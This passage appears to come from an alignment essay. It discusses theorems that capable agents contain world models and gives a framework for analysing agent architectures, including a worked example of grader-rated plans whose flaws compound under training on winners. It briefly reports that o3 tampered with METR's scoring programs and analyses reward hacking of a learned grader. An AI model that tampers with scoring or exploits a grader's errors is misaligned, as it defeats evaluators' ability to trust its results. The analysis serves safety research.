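The method uses choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The questioner tells the agent to press a blue button if it will try to make the door open at most $k$ times in 20 pulls, and a red button if it will try for more than $k$. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. If the probability is 0.3, it presses red for every $k$ up to 5 and blue from 6 onwards, so the questioner can infer from where it switches that the probability is close to 0.3.

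Let $P$ be the true probability of a change, $\hat P$ the estimate, $n$ the number of tries, and $\delta$ how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. Cifuentes proves that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac1n,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

The proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that chose a button by tossing a coin would reach half the best success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. With $\delta=0.2$, $P=0.3$ and 100 tries, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.08, but the agent must be competent at goals with 201 steps. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would require goals with thousands of steps. In experiments on a random world with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

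Richens and colleagues also proved that agents whose goals cover only the next step don't need a world model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a weaker requirement, that the agent does well on average over a set of goals.

A capable agent trained without a world model may still contain one, and "model-free" describes only how developers trained it. This is consistent with the shard-style account, in which shards care about things in the agent's model of the world. It doesn't show that the agent plans, because, as Richens and colleagues caution, their theorem proves that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for anything in particular.

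The theorem doesn't cover what the agent wants, because it assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal the questioner supplies. Two agents that would want opposite things if left alone could have the same world model. Some of the assumptions are also demanding. For example, the agent must always be able to return to earlier states, which isn't true in Sokoban, where a box stuck in a corner never comes out, or in a world where an agent can permanently delete files. Cifuentes's goals have no deadline, so when the agent can't see everything, the best strategy is often to wander at random after the first move. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if speed were rewarded.

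In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes suggests also distinguishing systems by where their competence comes from. He thinks that when a language model produces a skilful step, it is nearly always because people would write something similar in the same circumstances. A brain-like AI would produce the step because it is part of an explicit plan the AI wants to carry out. This separates an ordinary chatbot from the planning agents Byrnes worries about, but reasoning models are hard to place. For example, o3 tampered with METR's scoring programs, which people almost never did on the same tasks.

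### Four questions for a new architecture

A system can be shard-like in one part and target-like in another, so examining its parts is more useful than giving the whole system one label.

1. What proposes the candidates? If a trained network does, its history limits what the system can choose, whatever the score rewards.
2. What scores them? The score may come from code, a learned network or the proposer's own judgement. The aiming frame fits better when one score applies to every candidate.
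3. What stops the process? A fixed number of candidates limits how far the system can exploit errors in the score. A loop that continues until it succeeds has no such limit.
4. What do developers train on the results? If the proposer learns from the winners, the score's preferences become habits that remain after the score is gone.

A hypothetical agent samples eight plans from a language model and carries out the one a learned grader rates highest. The shard-style account describes which plans are available, since the language model generates them. The grader ranks all eight by a single score, so the aiming frame describes the choice among them. Choosing among only eight plans keeps the grader's influence modest until the designers start training the model on the winning plans.

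Suppose 5 per cent of the model's plans have a flaw that the grader always rates highly. If $p$ is the share of flawed plans, the chance that at least one of eight plans has the flaw is $1-(1-p)^8$, which is 34 per cent at first. A model that learned to imitate the winners perfectly would then write flawed plans 34 per cent of the time.

| Rounds of training on winners | Model writes a flawed plan | Agent chooses a flawed plan | Chance of a sound plan among eight |
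|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 34% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 34% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 96% | nearly 100% | 26% |

Real training would imitate the winners less perfectly, so the change would be slower. The outcome could also depend on chance, as the claim about path dependence predicts. A first round with 10,000 tasks would produce 80,000 plans. If only one plan in a million had the flaw, it would not appear in that round in about 92 per cent of training runs. In the other runs, the flaw would already be far more common among the winning plans than in the original model's output.

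The last column shows what happens if the designers discover the flaw and install a grader that rejects it. Before any training on winners, the new grader would almost always have a sound plan to choose. After two rounds of this training, it would have one for only about a quarter of tasks, and the designers would also have to retrain the language model.
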